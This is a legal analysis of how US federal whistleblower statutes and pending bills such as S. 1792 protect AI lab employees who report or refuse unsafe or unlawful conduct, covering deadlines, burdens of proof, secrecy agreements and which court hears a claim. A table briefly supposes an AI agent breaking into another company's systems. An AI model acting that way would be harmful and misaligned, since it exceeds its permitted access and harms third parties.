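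A safety researcher at Google who reports only that a model is dangerous has no claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but she may have one if she reports that the company is hiding the danger from its shareholders. The Labor Department's review board held in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011) that a report of mail or wire fraud need not involve shareholders. On that reading, the Act could also protect a report that a company lied to customers about a model's safety to get their money, though some courts have read the Act more narrowly.

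The claim starts at the Labor Department:

1. The employee files a complaint with the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration within 180 days of the retaliation.
2. The department investigates and can order the company to reinstate her with back pay.
3. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, she can start again in a federal district court, with a jury. Lawyers call this a kick-out provision.

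Her employer cannot force the claim into arbitration. She can recover lost pay, legal fees and other losses, but not punitive damages.

The Supreme Court made these claims easier to prove in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote reports for investors on mortgage-backed securities, and SEC rules required him to certify that they reflected his own views. He said leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to skew the reports in their favour. He told his supervisor, and UBS fired him soon after. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not proved that UBS intended to retaliate.

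The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. The Act divides the burden of proof as California's section 1102.6 does, and an employee does not have to show that the employer bore her ill will. A lab that dismisses a researcher because her complaints have made her team awkward to manage could therefore be liable even if nobody wanted to punish her. Murray did not get his money, because the appeals court ordered a new trial in 2025 on the ground that the judge had defined "contributing factor" too loosely for the jury.

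Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft are publicly traded, so the Act covers their US staff, including those at subsidiaries whose results appear in the parent's accounts. OpenAI is privately held. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and the Act will cover its staff once that registration takes effect. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so its employees' rights under the Act depend on whether SpaceX has registered shares.

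Staff at a private lab may have another way to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. An OpenAI employee who reported that her company was helping Microsoft mislead its shareholders could rely on that decision. It would help her much less if she reported that OpenAI was misleading its own investors.

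The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects whistleblowers at private companies as well as publicly traded ones (15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h)). An employee can sue directly in federal court, usually has at least three years to do so, and can recover double back pay. But she must have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC before the retaliation.

The property company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but before he told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, but he had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint.

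If an engineer at a private lab finds that it has exaggerated a model's safety to private investors, the responsible first step is often to tell a manager. Neither Act generally protects her if the lab fires her for that. Under the decision, she has to write to the SEC first, or at the same time, to be protected. Appeals courts have also held that employers can send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration.

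### Fraud on the government

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money or causes someone else to make one. Its retaliation clause, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h), protects employees, contractors and agents who act to support a lawsuit under the Act or make "other efforts to stop" a violation. An employee can sue directly in federal court within three years and can recover double back pay.

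Suppose an agency agrees to pay a lab only if its model passes a safety test, and the lab falsifies the result and bills for the work. The False Claims Act should protect an engineer who complains to her manager about this, because she is trying to stop a false claim for payment. The Act does not apply if the lab sends the same false result to a regulator that pays it nothing.

The clause may also protect some refusals. When Congress added "other efforts" to it in 2009, Representative Howard Berman, a sponsor of the change, said the words were meant to include refusals to take part in the misconduct behind a false claim. But the text does not mention refusal, and the employee must show that the employer knew she was trying to stop a fraud. An engineer who refuses to falsify the result can help show this by telling the employer why.

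### Staff of federal contractors

Two further statutes protect employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. One covers the Defense Department and NASA (10 U.S.C. 4701), and the other covers most civilian agencies (41 U.S.C. 4712). According to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), an employee is protected if she reports what she reasonably believes is gross mismanagement of a federal contract, gross waste of federal money, abuse of authority or a violation of law related to a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

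The clause about danger may be the most useful part of existing federal law for AI lab staff. The other categories mention a federal contract, a grant or federal money, but this one does not. An engineer at a lab with a federal contract could therefore argue that the statutes protect her report of danger from any of its models, including one the government has never bought. A lab would answer that Congress was concerned with federal spending. Representative Eric Burlison read the clause that way in July 2026, telling the House that the danger must relate to a contract or grant (Congressional Record, 2026). The engineer has the better argument from the text, but a court might still read the clause more narrowly.

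Under this reading, the employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, whose lab releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks without clearly breaking the law, might have a federal claim. The lab would have to hold a federal contract, and she would have to show a specific danger to public safety. She would also have to report to a recipient listed in the statutes: members of Congress and committee staff, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, courts, or people at the company responsible for handling misconduct. The statutes do not list journalists, or a government body that tests AI models but has no role in the contract.

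An employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct there. If the agency denies relief or has not decided after 210 days, she can sue in federal district court and ask for a jury. In October 2026, a federal jury in Colorado found a defence contractor liable under the defence statute and for wrongful discharge, and the former employee won $1.2 million (Dupont, 2026, *DOD Contractor Owes $1.2M In Whistleblower Suit, Jury Says*).

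Most leading labs do some federal work. In 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, though Anthropic's dispute with the administration has since put its government business in doubt. Microsoft and Google have places on the department's main cloud-computing contract, and SpaceX has large contracts with NASA and the military. Meta's position is less clear, but its work with the defence company Anduril on headsets for soldiers could make it a subcontractor.

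OpenAI signed an "other transaction" agreement, a type that Congress exempted from many of the usual procurement rules. A lab with only that kind of agreement could argue that it is not a contractor under the statute. The statute excludes work for intelligence agencies. A separate law forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' staff but leaves enforcement to the executive branch.

An executive order issued by President Trump on 20 November 2026 has complicated reports to Congress. It requires contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever the White House considers privileged. National Law Review notes that the order cannot override the whistleblower statutes, and that employers generally cannot make an employee seek approval before a protected disclosure. But the statutes allow a contractor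 to act against an employee if an official, acting within his authority, gives it a mandatory instruction to do so. No court has decided whether an instruction under the order could qualify.

### The Contractors Act of 2026

Neither contractor statute protects an employee who refuses an order but reports nothing. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would protect that employee if obeying the order would mean breaking a law, rule or regulation connected with a federal contract or grant.

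The bill's disclosure clause covers what the employee "reasonably believes", but its refusal clause omits those words, a weakness it shares with California's law. Senator Gary Peters, who introduced the bill, told the Senate that it would protect employees who refuse to do something "they believe is illegal", according to the Congressional Record for 29 April. Courts that read statutes closely may not give his description much weight. The California and Florida courts treated the same kind of difference in wording as deliberate and required the order to be actually unlawful.

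The bill would also stop employers from sending these claims to arbitration. The current statutes forbid any waiver of an employee's "rights and remedies", but in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) the Fifth Circuit held that an employer could still enforce an arbitration clause against a claim under the civilian statute. The bill would add the word "forum" to the ban on waivers and explicitly cover arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. It would also remove the exception for mandatory instructions from officials.

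The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill on 29 April 2026 and the current one, S. 4631, on 21 May, both without objection. The May text in the Congressional Record would cover contractors working for intelligence agencies. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July. It went onto the Senate's calendar the next day, according to U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). The House version leaves out intelligence contractors, and the two chambers must agree on one text before the bill can go to the president, as FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* explains.

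On 30 November the House took up S. 4631 "as amended", under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026). According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the bill won a voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who was managing it, then objected that too few members were present. This is a common way to get a recorded vote, and the chair postponed the vote. The floor log of the Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives (2026), shows no action on the bill on 3 December and lists the next legislative business for 8 December.

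If the House passes an amended text, the Senate will have to approve it. Any bill that has not passed both chambers in the same form by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse. This bill looks more likely to pass than most whistleblower bills because both chambers have already passed versions of it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has not got as far, and was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

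### Secrecy agreements

Many lab employees sign confidentiality agreements that make them afraid to report anything. Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that some AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from taking concerns to the federal government. Two federal rules already limit such agreements, but neither lets employees bring a claim if they lose their jobs.

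The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower reward. An agreement can therefore break the rule even if it expressly allows reports to the SEC.

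The July 2024 complaint about OpenAI relied on this rule. In a letter to the SEC's chairman, which The Washington Post obtained, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. No penalty or settlement has become public.

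Only the SEC can enforce the rule, and it covers only communications about securities violations. An agreement that stopped an engineer from telling the Energy Department that a model can produce information about nuclear weapons would not violate it. Federal contractors face a broader restriction. According to National Law Review, a clause in most federal contracts forbids confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators.

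The other protection is a trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress created in 2016. An employee is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that fails to do so cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the federal trade-secret statute.

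The immunity depends on why she took the documents, which can be hard to establish early in a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying he was reporting wrongdoing. The judge refused because nothing yet showed what was in the documents or how the employee meant to use them.

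Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an engineer who gives evaluation results to the California attorney general because she suspects a violation of SB 53 should be safe from a trade-secret suit. The lab may still be able to dismiss her for breaking its confidentiality rules, unless another law protects the report. She gets no immunity if she reports a danger that she does not think is illegal, or if she gives the results to a journalist. The act also does not excuse breaking into a system to get them.

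### Refusal clauses Congress has already written

Congress has protected refusals in other dangerous industries. Since 1992, the nuclear safety statute, 42 U.S.C. 5851, has protected an employee who refuses to engage in a practice that federal nuclear law makes unlawful, provided she has told her employer what the alleged illegality is. Minnesota's statute also requires an employee to give her reasons. Under the federal statute, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. Since 2005, she has also been able to go to federal court if the department has not decided within a year, an option that Garg, the quality assurance engineer in Texas, did not have in the 1980s.

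The consumer product safety statute, 15 U.S.C. 2087, gives employees more protection. Congress added it in 2008 after recalls of toys containing lead. It covers employees of manufacturers, distributors and retailers who object to or refuse to take part in "any activity, policy, practice, or assigned task" that they reasonably believe violates the product safety laws, even if they are mistaken. An employee can take her complaint to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided it after 210 days, or within 90 days of receiving a decision.

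This second statute already covers a small part of the AI industry. Google and Meta make household devices, so an engineer there who refused to hide a fire risk in a smart speaker could use it. It probably does not cover a chatbot, because the law defines a consumer product as an "article", a term that is hard to apply to software alone. Even if it did, an employee would need to identify a product safety law that they reasonably believed the company was breaking, and none limits what an AI model may do.

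Congress has put similar refusal clauses in its laws on car safety, food safety and consumer finance, so one for AI would not be new to federal employment law. Deciding which orders it should cover would be harder, because the existing clauses mostly depend on detailed safety rules that Congress or an agency had already written, and federal law has few such rules for AI models.

### Which AI safety concerns are covered?

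Two other federal laws protect some lab staff. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects any company's employees who report criminal price-fixing or similar agreements between competitors. The Clean Air Act protects an employee who reports illegal emissions from a data centre's gas turbines, but she must file a retaliation complaint within 30 days, and she cannot take the case to a federal district court if the Labor Department is slow to decide it.

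A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), is broader. Anyone who deliberately retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence can go to prison for up to ten years. The statute applies to all employers and expressly covers interference with someone's job. But employees cannot sue under it, so they have to persuade a prosecutor to act.

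The San Francisco engineer who silently refuses to sign a false safety statement would usually have no federal claim, even though signing would be a federal crime. She might have one under the False Claims Act if the statement were meant to obtain government money and the lab knew why she was refusing. If the Contractors Act passes, it would protect her when the statement relates to a federal contract.

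| Concern | Federal law that may protect a report | Main condition | Does it protect a silent refusal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab misleads investors about safety | Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank | A publicly traded company, or an earlier report to the SEC | No |
| The lab falsifies a test to get paid by an agency | False Claims Act and the contractor statutes | Government money or a federal contract | Probably not, unless the lab knows why she refused |
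| The lab lies to an agency that pays it nothing | Usually none | The criminal statute applies if she tells law enforcement | No |
| The lab breaks SB 53 or RAISE | Usually none | The contractor statutes may apply if the breach also endangers the public | No |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's systems | Usually none | The contractor statutes may apply if the intrusion endangers the public | No |
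| Weak security could let someone steal a model's weights | Usually none | The contractor statutes may apply if it breaks a rule related to a federal contract | No |
| A lawful model could help someone build a biological weapon | The contractor statutes | The lab holds a federal contract or grant, and the danger is substantial and specific | No |
| An AI device in the home breaks a product safety rule | Consumer product safety law | The employer makes or sells the device | Yes, if she reasonably believes it breaks the rule |
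| AI development in general is heading towards loss of control | None | No statute covers a danger this general | No |

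## What would the federal AI whistleblower bills change?

Federal law now protects an AI lab employee mainly when investors, public money or a government contract are involved. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would remove those conditions. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Its House companion is H.R. 3460. An employee punished for reporting a danger or a breach of federal law could take a retaliation claim to federal court. As introduced, the bill would not protect an employee for refusing an order.

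### What an employee could report

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers information about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Technology is emerging if it is at least about as capable as the best systems of its time. The bill would therefore protect an engineer who warned that weak security exposed the weights of her lab's newest model, even if the lab had no federal contract. It might not cover a warning about a model two generations old.

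An AI violation is either of two things:

- a violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The clause on federal law is very broad. A lab that cheats its data labellers of overtime pay arguably breaks federal law "during" the development of AI, though few people would call that an AI risk. The bill also covers almost any business that pays people to work, so it might protect a nurse who reported that her hospital was using diagnostic software in breach of a federal rule.

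The clause on danger matters more to AI lab staff. Sayidali and colleagues call it the bill's defining feature, because many of the most serious risks from frontier models are not yet illegal. Under this clause, the employee in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack hypothetical could take the test results to a government agency without having to show that the model's release broke any law.

But she would have to report a failure to respond as well as the danger. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the bill for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, recommends that Congress delete that requirement. It argues that no other federal whistleblower law has one like it, that courts would need years to work out what an "appropriate" response is, and that a lab could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

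They overstate the burden a little. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so an employee would need only good reason to think the lab's response was inadequate. The wording is a bigger problem for early warnings. If a researcher finds that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, tells her manager the same day, and is fired the next morning, the lab's lawyers can argue that the lab had not yet had time to respond, so she had no failure to report.

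Under the bill, an employee could report to a supervisor, anyone else at the company who she reasonably believes can deal with the misconduct, a regulator or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill also covers people who assist an official investigation. It protects former employees and independent contractors, whom California's legislature dropped from SB 53. Like SB 53, it does not protect disclosures to journalists.

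A breach of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would count as an AI violation only if it also broke federal law or amounted to a failure to respond to a danger. Gitau and colleagues call it perverse for a federal law to protect less than some state laws do, and they want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. The omission would do less harm if employees could still bring claims under state law.

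### Labor Department first, then a jury

An employee could not go straight to court. The bill borrows its procedure from 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), part of a statute that Congress passed in 2000 to protect airline workers who report safety problems. A claim would proceed as follows:

1. She files a complaint with the Labor Department. Section 42121(b) gives her 90 days from the retaliation.
2. The department notifies everyone her complaint names and investigates. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it can order her reinstatement. The employer can ask for a hearing, but must take her back in the meantime.
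3. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in a federal district court. The amount at stake does not matter, and either side can have a jury.
4. If the department does decide in time, the losing side can only ask a federal appeals court to review the decision.

Step 3 is the kick-out provision, which would let the San Francisco engineer into federal court without either diversity or the *Grable* test.

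S. 1792 gives an employee six years from the retaliation, or three years from the date she learned the key facts, to bring a lawsuit, and never more than ten years. These limits apply only to the lawsuit, although Legal 500 describes them as a six-year period for filing a claim. She cannot sue unless she has first filed a complaint with the Department of Labor within 90 days, so an employee who waited four months to see a lawyer could already have lost her claim. The bill's limits on lawsuits also appear in the Dodd-Frank Act, but that act lets whistleblowers sue directly. Sarbanes-Oxley has a complaint procedure similar to the bill's but sets its own deadline of 180 days, and Congress could add a similar provision to S. 1792.

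Section 42121(b), like California's section 1102.6, shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal.

S. 1792 applies these burdens to "a complaint filed with the Secretary of Labor" but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not expressly apply them to the later lawsuit. A lab could argue that in court an employee must meet a harder test and prove that it would have kept her if she had not made the report. A judge might well reject that argument, since it would be odd for the burden to change halfway through a dispute. But the issue could decide the case of an employee with a mixed work record.

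A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. The bill does not mention punitive damages, which California's public-policy tort allows.

No contract could waive a whistleblower's rights under the bill or require her to go to arbitration first. The ban names arbitration, which the contractor statute in *Robertson v. Intratek* did not. But it protects only those rights, so if she also sued under California Labor Code section 1102.5(c), the lab might be able to send that claim to an arbitrator while a jury heard the federal one.

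### Why a silent refusal would not be enough

S. 1792 protects only acts that involve giving information or taking part in an investigation. Gitau and colleagues write that it "stops short of protecting refusal to do unlawful acts". The San Francisco engineer who refuses to sign the false safety statement would therefore have to say something before the bill could help her.

| What she does | Would S. 1792 as introduced protect her? |
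| --- | --- |
| Tells the agency that the model failed the test and the lab plans to hide it | Yes, if her belief is reasonable |
| Tells her manager she will not sign because the statement is false and signing would be a crime | Probably |
| Refuses without giving a reason, or says she is too busy | No |
| Reports to the company's compliance office and then refuses | Yes for the report, no for the refusal |
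| Gives the test results to a journalist | No |
| Helps a colleague write a report | Only if it counts as assisting an official investigation or case |

The answer in the second row is "probably" because the lab would have two arguments. It could argue that nobody had broken the law yet, since she never signed. The Labor Department's review board rejected a similar argument under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Sylvester v. Parexel*, holding that an employee may report a violation she reasonably believes is about to happen. The lab could also argue that she told her manager nothing he did not already know. Congress ruled out that argument for federal employees in 2012, and the California Supreme Court did so for section 1102.5 in *Kolla's*, but S. 1792 has no clause ruling it out.

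Even if her explanation counts as a report, the lab could say that it fired her for not signing the statement and would have done so whatever reason she gave. Under the bill, an employer wins if it proves that it would have fired her without the report. A judge might be reluctant to accept refusing to commit a crime as a good reason for firing someone, but the bill's text doesn't rule it out. She would be safer if she reported the problem to the compliance office or the agency before the signing deadline, so that a record of the report existed before she refused.

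Gitau and colleagues propose to fix this with a clause protecting an employee who refuses a directive that she "reasonably believes" would require her to violate any federal law, or a state law on AI. They cite the law for federal employees as a precedent, but that law covers refusals of orders that "would require" a violation and does not mention belief. Their clause would therefore be more generous than both that law and California's section 1102.5(c), which also requires an actual violation. It would not cover an order to release a model that is dangerous but lawful, so an employee in New York would still have more protection under her own state's law.

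### The gaps that supporters want closed

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but identify three gaps in it and the related proposals. They think existing federal law shows how to close each one.

The bills protect employees only after they report a concern. A lab could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a protected report, but it could still ask everyone to sign one, and many employees would not know that it was unenforceable against such reports. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report that found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. They want a ban like the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it unlawful to impose such an agreement. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one led to an $18 million penalty. A ban in S. 1792 would also need an agency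 to enforce it. Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation.

The bills also cover only people whom a company pays. Labs rely on unpaid academics and outside testers to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, and can cut off their access over unwelcome results. Someone who works for an independent evaluation organisation has an employer, but it is not the lab she wants to report. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone whom a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That seems right for people who run safety tests, although reinstatement and double back pay are poor remedies for someone who has lost access rather than a salary.

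The third gap concerns equity. Median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares, and they often treat the value of shares in a private company as speculative. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding one sentence that would make it unlawful retaliation to take back a whistleblower's equity. That might not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo, because he risked his shares by refusing to sign an exit agreement, not by making a protected report.

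Gitau and colleagues also want to help employees on work visas, who may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs. Their proposal would treat it as retaliation if an employer withdrew a visa petition because of a report, and would let the employee stay and work while her complaint was pending. It would also presume retaliation if a lab acted against an employee within 90 days of her report, and would make an injunction available during the case, as SB 53 does.

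### The defence bill and the House drafts

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 as an amendment, SA 6115, to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They think the amendment gives the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes the Act every year. They say it improves on S. 1792 by covering contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. If the amendment follows S. 1792 as closely as they suggest, it would provide the same route to federal court and would also leave refusals unprotected.

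The House began with a much larger proposal, the 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 4 June. One part combines whistleblower protections with rules on transparency and independent audits for frontier developers. Companies that broke the draft's safety rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Sayidali and colleagues praise its whistleblower provisions only "to an extent". Neither they nor Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* mention a right to refuse among the draft's protections.

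Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require developers of the most capable models to disclose details about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work. None of these duties would give an employee a right to sue, so she would need to base a claim on another law.

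The FRONTIER Act could still protect refusals indirectly, as SB 53 does. Under California's section 1102.5(c), an engineer could refuse to hide an incident that the FRONTIER Act required her lab to report. If Congress also passed S. 1792, a breach of the FRONTIER Act would count as an AI violation that she could report.

### Where the bills stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. Twenty-two groups wrote to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill was still pending more than a year later.

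In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reports the attempt but does not name an objector. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's bills in the last week before the election recess. The Senate had passed the contractor whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in May.

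An objection to another AI bill that month suggests one argument against S. 1792. On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models. Paul said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*.

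The definitions in S. 1792 are broad enough to invite the same complaint. But the bill doesn't require anyone to build anything, and an employer that does not retaliate owes nothing under it. Employers have a stronger objection to its vaguer terms. A company cannot easily know whether it has responded "appropriately" to a danger, and it could owe double back pay if it guesses wrong about which complaints the law protects. Gitau and colleagues want to remove the same phrase because they think it hurts employees, so both sides might accept a clearer definition.

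Another likely objection is that whistleblowers could reveal trade secrets. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of giving information to officials or people inside the company, which should prevent most leaks to competitors. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to public disclosures if other channels had failed or the danger was imminent and serious. That change would probably lose the bill some support because, as they acknowledge, US law has no precedent for it.

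None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating what to attach to the defence bill, with most attention on chip exports to China. SA 6115 will become law only if the negotiators include it in the final text. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Trahan has since been rewriting the act and may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in the roundup.

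Separate Senate talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also stalled by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

If S. 1792 lapses in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. That won't necessarily hurt the bill, since half its original sponsors are Democrats.

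### What would happen to state claims?

S. 1792 has no clause on state law. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly preserves employees' rights under state law, and Congress added a similar clause to the nuclear whistleblower statute in 1992. A lab might argue that without such a clause, the new federal claim would replace state claims.

The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *English v. General Electric* (1990). Vera English, a technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. She left some contamination on a table, marked it with red tape, and showed her supervisor days later that it was still there. The company disciplined her for not cleaning it up and eventually dismissed her. She complained to the Labor Department under the nuclear whistleblower statute but missed the 30-day deadline. The statute then had no clause preserving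 state claims. She sued under state law for the distress the company had caused her.

General Electric argued that her state claim conflicted with the federal scheme, which had a short deadline, generally did not allow punitive damages, and denied any remedy to workers who deliberately caused a safety violation. The Court unanimously disagreed. It found no sign that Congress had meant to take away state remedies, and did not think the option of a state claim would stop employees from using the federal procedure. The same reasoning should preserve claims under section 1102.5 and section 740 if S. 1792 passes, including for an employee who missed the bill's 90-day deadline.

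The public-policy tort is less secure in some states. In *Wiles v. Medina Auto Parts* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court refused to allow the tort for a violation of the federal family leave statute because it already gave workers adequate remedies. An Ohio court could reason the same way about a report that S. 1792 covered. Washington's supreme court rejected that approach in 2015. The risk is smaller for employees who refuse without reporting anything, because S. 1792 would give them no federal remedy. A clause preserving state claims would reduce the risk further.

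The House proposals pose a different threat because they would override some of the state laws employees now rely on. The June draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. It would not affect state rules on how people use AI, or general laws on subjects such as privacy and consumer protection. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Critics told Semafor that this would stop states from adopting stronger rules. According to Politico, Trahan's rewritten version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law.

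Section 1102.5 and section 740 apply to every industry, so they should survive either version. SB 53's whistleblower sections are less certain to survive because they apply only to frontier developers. A lab would argue that they are part of a law on AI development, and an employee would argue that they regulate employment.

Even if the general statutes remain in force, employees would lose some grounds for refusal. SB 53 forbids publishing a false safety framework, so an engineer in California can now refuse to do it. If Congress overrode that rule, she could refuse only if a federal rule or another state law forbade it. She might then have only a federal law to name in her complaint, and would lose the easiest way to keep her case out of federal court. Even then, the *Eastman* decision suggests that a judge would usually send the case back to state court.

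President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to recommend a federal law that would override them. The order itself cannot repeal a state statute, so a lab could not defeat a claim under SB 53 by citing the order. Members of Congress have introduced several bills to cancel it, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*.

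### Could a state court hear the new claim?

S. 1792 sends lawsuits to "the appropriate district court of the United States" and does not mention state courts, but state courts could probably hear them too. The Supreme Court presumes that state courts can hear any federal claim unless Congress has clearly ruled that out, and authorizing federal courts to hear a claim is not enough to exclude state courts. In *Tafflin v. Levitt* (1990), the Court unanimously held that state courts could hear claims under the federal racketeering statute, which also names only federal courts. Later that year, in *Yellow Freight System v. Donnelly*, it reached the same result for federal job discrimination claims, which, like claims under S. 1792, start with a complaint to an agency.

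A lab would probably fail if it argued in response that S. 1792 lists only two ways to seek relief, a complaint to the Labor Department and a suit in a federal district court, because the racketeering statute named that court just as specifically.

But an employee who brought the new claim in state court might not be able to keep it there. Phil Breuer sued his former employer in a Florida court for unpaid overtime under a federal statute that lets workers "maintain" a suit in state or federal court. He argued that "maintain" gave him the right to keep the case in state court. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete of Brevard* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the employer could remove the case to federal court, because a defendant may remove a federal claim unless Congress expressly forbids it. S. 1792 does not expressly forbid removal.

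If the San Francisco engineer added an S. 1792 claim to her California claims, the lab could take the whole case to federal court. If she left it out, the lab could do little with the bill to get there, because under *Willy* an employer cannot remove a case to federal court by pointing to a federal whistleblower remedy that the employee did not use.

She would still have to time the two claims carefully. She could sue under California law at once, while the 180 days ran at the Labor Department. But if the California case reached a final judgment first, the lab could argue that the judgment also barred her federal claim, because both claims arose from the same dismissal.

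## Is a federal court the better forum, and can anyone but Congress open it?

S. 1792 would let a dismissed lab employee put her case before a federal jury if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days. The argument for giving her that option has three premises:

1. Claims under state law seldom reach federal court.
2. Dismissed AI lab staff are worse off as a result.
3. Only Congress can change this.

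The argument conflates the right to protection, which determines whether a lab may punish an employee for refusing an order, with the right to a federal forum, which determines only which court decides the dispute. An engineer in Georgia, which does not recognise the public-policy tort, may have no claim, and access to a federal court would not give her one. An engineer in New York already has a claim if she reasonably believed the order was illegal.

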